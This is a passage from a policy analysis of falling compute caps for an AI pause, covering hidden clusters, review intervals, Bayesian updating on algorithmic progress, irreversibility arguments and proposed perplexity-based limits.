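For a pause longer than this, governments must either make hidden runs smaller, which chip controls do, or lower g. Scher and colleagues mention reducing the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 to 8 H100s if necessary. Halving the limit lowers U by 0.3 OOM, which adds less than four months when g is 10 times a year. Reducing it from 16 H100s to one adds 14 months (own calculations), but requires inspecting far more people and businesses.

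Developers could also undo these gains by training one model across many small clusters, each within the limit. Ten linked clusters would raise U by one OOM if they lost no efficiency. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, although he notes that a competent adversary might evade this monitoring. Chip controls are most useful against large hidden clusters. Reducing the largest cluster anyone could hide from 1,000 chips to 16 would lower U by 1.8 OOM (own calculation).

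Slowing g helps more, because it reduces algorithmic progress in every year of the pause. If research limits halved g across the wide distribution, they would achieve more than any margin that starts from 10^24 FLOP could. The longest pause at a 10% risk would double, from 2.4 years to 4.7. With a level margin of 2 OOM, the cap would need to fall only 2.8-fold a year for a five-year pause, instead of 20-fold, and it would stay above 10^22 FLOP for more than four years (own calculations).

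It is much less certain that governments could halve g. Scher and colleagues think monitoring the relevant researchers is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. They propose interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may be as unwilling to open secret research programmes as secret data centres. Limits on human researchers would also reduce g far less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

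Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. The calculations here suggest that a cap alone could work for a little longer if hidden runs have to be short, and for about as long as Barnett estimates if they can last a year and progress is near the top of Ho's range. Under the wide distribution, a government that plans a pause of more than about two years should put research limits and chip tracking in place from the start, because inspectors will need time to make them work and the cap will be near its floor by then.

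## Revising the rate as evidence arrives

The margins worked out so far are large mainly because they have to last for the whole pause. If officials measured algorithmic progress every year and reset the cap, an error in the rate would have only a year to build up. How much smaller the margin could then be depends on how well officials can measure progress, and a cap would take away much of the data that researchers now use to measure it.

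### How often to review

Suppose the cap falls 10-fold a year, the central estimate of the wide distribution, and the level margin must cover any true rate up to the 90th percentile, 50-fold a year. The two rates differ by 0.70 OOM a year, so a schedule that runs for T years between reviews needs a margin of 0.70 × T OOM. The last column of the table assumes a danger level of 10^26 FLOP (own calculations).

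| Time between reviews | Level margin needed | Highest safe starting cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2-fold | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 5-fold | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 25-fold | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 5 years | 3,100-fold | 3.2 × 10^22 |

A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP, 2 OOM below that danger level, could go 2.9 years between reviews (own calculation).

Each review has to reset the cap as well as the rate at which it falls. If progress turns out to be 50-fold a year, the first year uses up the whole 5-fold margin, and officials have to make an extra 5-fold cut to restore it. If they only made the cap fall faster from then on, the law would keep permitting models right at the danger level.

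Delays count as part of the interval. If the data are six months old when a yearly review begins and governments then take three months to act, the cap in force just before the next change is based on evidence that is 21 months old. The margin then has to be 17-fold instead of 5-fold (own calculation).

Reviews also protect against a change in the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Some of this may reflect growing compute, so neither figure measures g directly. But suppose a cap had been falling by 0.5 OOM a year, in step with algorithms, and algorithmic progress then sped up by 90%. The cap would have allowed 2.8 times the intended effective compute after one year and 8 times after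 two (own calculations).

If the rate of algorithmic progress changes often, the risk of failure recurs. A 10% chance of failure in each of five independent years gives a 41% chance of at least one failure (own calculation). If the rate is steady and officials measure it well, nearly all the risk falls in the first year.

### Updating on one year of data

The 5-fold margin assumes that officials learn exactly how much efficiency has improved. In practice they would have a noisy estimate, which they should combine with what they already believed. If the prior for g is normal with standard deviation s, and the measurement has a normal error with standard deviation e, the new standard deviation is

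s_new = 1/√(1/s² + 1/e²)

The new central estimate is an average of the old one and the measurement, weighted in proportion to 1/s² and 1/e². For the wide distribution, s is 0.545 OOM a year. If e is 0.5, somewhat more than the 0.37 spread in the central values of the four pooled studies, the measurement gets 54% of the weight and s_new is 0.37. At a cost ratio of 9:1, the rate margin then falls from 0.70 to 0.47 OOM a year. The table shows how the schedule changes with the measured rate (own calculations).

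| Measured progress | New central estimate | Yearly fall in the cap at 9:1 |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement yet | 10 times a year | 50 times |
| 3 times a year | 5.2 times a year | 15 times |
| 10 times a year | 10 times a year | 30 times |
| 30 times a year | 18 times a year | 54 times |

If algorithmic progress is measured at the old central estimate, the cap can fall 30-fold a year instead of 50-fold, because officials need less protection against rates they haven't seen. A measurement of 26 times a year would leave the cap's rate of fall unchanged, and even 30 times a year would barely increase it. Under the wide distribution, there is a 71% chance that the measurement will be below 26 (own calculations). A government that starts with harsh cuts can therefore truthfully tell critics that it expects to ease them.

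A yearly review is well worth holding even when its measurements are noisy, though the noise reduces its benefit. After one noisy review, officials remain unsure of both the present level of efficiency and its future growth, so the margin has to be about 9-fold by the end of the second year. It would be 5-fold if they measured perfectly and 25-fold if they held no review (own calculations).

Repeating the measurement helps less if the measurements share an error. With independent errors, the 9:1 rate margin falls to 0.38 after two measurements and 0.27 after five. If 0.3 of the 0.5 measurement error is shared, the margin falls only to 0.38 after five (own calculations, combining the shared and independent parts as variances).

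Such errors are plausible because outsiders mostly guess how much compute companies use. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. If analysts overestimated the compute of one year's models threefold but got the previous year's right, they would underestimate a year of progress by 0.48 OOM (own calculation), nearly as much as the whole assumed error.

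*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls this disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters may be closer to dangerous training than planners had assumed. But even this disclosure is imprecise. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Inspectors with access to training records could find out in a day whether they did.

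Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would help set the schedule, and would also reduce uncertainty about whether AI research can accelerate on its own. In Tadepalli's model, learning that rate would by itself resolve 45% of this uncertainty, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

### A forecast that has come due

Aaron Scher ended his analysis of catch-up progress with a forecast that could have served as a trial of such a review, and Rohin Shah gave his own while they debated it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the ten-benchmark index Scher used, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Both forecast the least compute that anyone would have used, by 29 September 2026, to train a model scoring 65 (yearly factors are own calculations).

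| Forecaster | Least compute by 29 September 2026 | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 times (2 to 200) |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13 times (4 to 63) |

The narrow distribution's central rate of 2.7 times a year implies 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP (own calculation), which is outside Shah's interval but inside Scher's.

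The deadline has passed, but neither of them appears to have published a result. The question is hard to settle, partly because Shah made his forecast assuming that the index would behave predictably for a year. The answer also depends on a single model, the one with the lowest compute figure, and a model is more likely to hold that position if someone has underestimated its compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave progress of about 200 times a year, until he found that the compute figures for a couple of small models were wrong.

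Even a clear result would have changed a regulator's view only modestly. Suppose the regulator had thought the narrow and wide distributions equally likely, and treated the result as a measurement with an error of 0.5 OOM. A 20-fold fall would have raised the probability of the wide distribution from 50% to 71%, and a 2.7-fold fall would have lowered it to 34%. Nearly settling the question would have taken about a 100-fold fall, which would have raised the probability to 96% (own calculations). Forecasts like these are still worth making for every review, because a record of several would show whose method to trust.

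### Measuring progress under a cap

Most current estimates of algorithmic progress need a steady supply of new models. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index*, for example, estimates software progress from models that advance the state of the art. Under a cap, nobody may train a larger model, so the supply of these models stops. Developers who break the law won't publish their methods, and restrictions on research would lead people to hide some of the remaining work.

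Benchmarks would cause problems too. Models usually outgrow them, and the newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If a cap held capability constant, models would take longer to outgrow a test, but developers would also have years to tune their models to its questions. Testers would therefore need a stock of unreleased questions.

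Officials would have better data than researchers have now, because inspectors would know the exact compute and methods for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the band that the draft by Scher and colleagues puts under monitoring. They could also watch for improvement in the best legal model, which should perform about as well each year as in the first if the cap is falling at the right rate. If g is 50-fold a year and the cap falls only 10-fold, the longest task that a legal model can complete should about double in the first year, on the relation between compute and time horizon used earlier (own calculation). That change is big enough to notice, but probably not to measure precisely.

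Developers who expect a good score to bring a tighter cap might train a slightly worse model for the test or save their best methods for later. To avoid this, inspectors could train some models themselves. They could use the best first-day methods at 10^22, 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, do the same a year later with the best methods then known, and compare how much compute each set of methods needs to reach a given loss. The two sets of runs together would take less than a third of the compute of one run at the starting cap (own calculation). Because the inspectors choose the methods, a lab's skill can't influence the size of the run, which deals with Whitfill's selection problem. Running three sizes would also show whether new methods save less compute in smaller models.

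These experiments would miss anything secret programmes had discovered, so the measured rate would be a lower bound on what a cheat could achieve. Governments would also have little time to run them, because a cap that falls 10-fold a year reaches 10^22 FLOP in two years, leaving no monitored band. They should therefore do most of the measuring in the first year, when it is also most useful.

Officials could also watch for signs that g is about to rise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures from inside the company. The share of research done by AI is the most useful of these for adjusting a cap, because it could rise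 before any new model shows the effect. Reviews should also check periodically whether compute figures still capture what makes models capable, and update them if they don't, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* recommends.

### Whether tightening should be easier than loosening

Economists have a standard argument for caution when more evidence is coming. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that someone could develop now or later. Development destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting keeps both choices open. If people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has a value that a comparison of average benefits leaves out, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry found much the same in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*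 (1974), showing that a planner who replaces an uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too readily.

The same reasoning applies to a cap. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress is so fast that a loose cap would allow a dangerous model within a year, lowering the chance of a great future by 30 percentage points. The expected loss from the loose cap is then 6 points. Suppose a tight cap lowers the chance of a great future by 2 points a year, which is roughly the loss on the earlier assumptions if a tight cap doubles the yearly risk that the agreement collapses. If the governments had to fix one cap for five years, they would lose 10 points with the tight one, so they should choose the loose one. If they will learn the rate after a year, they should start with the tight cap. They would then lose 2 points in the first year and have a 20% chance of losing another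 8 over the next four, for an expected loss of 3.6 points (own calculations).

The danger and the costs are the same in both cases. Starting tight becomes the better choice only because the governments can loosen the cap later, and in this example only if they learn the rate within two and a half years (own calculation). Promising a review without paying for the measurements would therefore undermine the case for a tight start.

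Barnett uses a similar argument to urge governments to keep the ability to restrain AI even if they see no need to use it yet. The argument is weaker for harsh cuts, because a treaty's collapse may also be irreversible. In the example, the 2 points a year include that risk. If the harm from a tight cap exceeded about 3.3 points a year, starting tight would be worse than choosing the loose cap, even if governments learned the rate after one year (own calculation).

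It is reasonable to make the cap easier to tighten than to loosen, but officials should still give high and low measurements of progress equal weight. If they sped up the cap's fall after every high measurement and never slowed it after a low one, noise alone would drive up the rate of decline. Suppose true progress is 10 times a year and each yearly measurement has an error of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The highest of five measurements would typically be about 38 times a year (own calculation).

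One workable arrangement would let either government speed up the schedule until the next review and require both to agree before slowing it. Any emergency cut would lapse at the review unless new measurements supported it. The current draft allows thirty days for an emergency change, which is too short to gather much evidence. If either side can tighten the cap alone, the country with weaker AI might do so to hold back its rival, but the cut would bind both countries and last a year at most.

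Without a regular procedure, thresholds move late and in large steps. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers' models. That tenfold reduction equals one year of algorithmic progress at the central estimate of the wide distribution. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had fallen outside the rules because they relied on the old threshold alone.

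### Limiting a score instead of compute

A limit on measured ability might seem to make this forecasting unnecessary. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for something close to this, with limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal suggests using perplexity as the measure and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. It doesn't say where that limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it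 a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is harsh but fair as long as those details are missing.

Pachocki (2026) made the scientific case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's scores. On the company's main test, a lower log-perplexity means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

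Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. The main attraction of a limit on perplexity is that nobody has to forecast improvements in pretraining.

However, models also improve without a change in perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although they were released nearly three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A limit that allowed only slightly better prediction than GPT-4's would probably have permitted GPT-5.2. The scores may not be fully reliable, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and had little unseen text to test on.

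Kaplan welcomed the publication and released Anthropic's own curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that developers could easily game such a limit and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That push is the more serious problem for a cap, because developers would shift effort into a part of training that the limit doesn't measure. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' curves can be compared by shape but not by height, because each lab tests on its own data.

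So a perplexity limit still requires a forecast, but only of the gains made after pretraining rather than of all algorithmic progress. If total progress is a factor of 10 a year and pretraining accounts for a factor of 3, the remaining factor of 3.3 is 0.52 OOM a year, about half the original drift (own calculation). A perplexity limit would have to tighten by an equivalent amount each year to hold capability constant, and by more if developers could spend unlimited compute on reinforcement learning. Researchers have also measured the gains made after pretraining less well than the other gains.

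Someone would still have to decide which score is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Inspectors can't test a model they haven't found, so they would also need an estimate of g to judge when a hidden cluster could train a dangerous model.

Perplexity is more useful as evidence for reviewing the cap than as a replacement for it. If inspectors measured it for every monitored run, on the same private text and with a correction for tokenizers, they would see each year how much less compute pretraining needs to reach a given perplexity. They could then focus the harder capability tests on gains made after pretraining.
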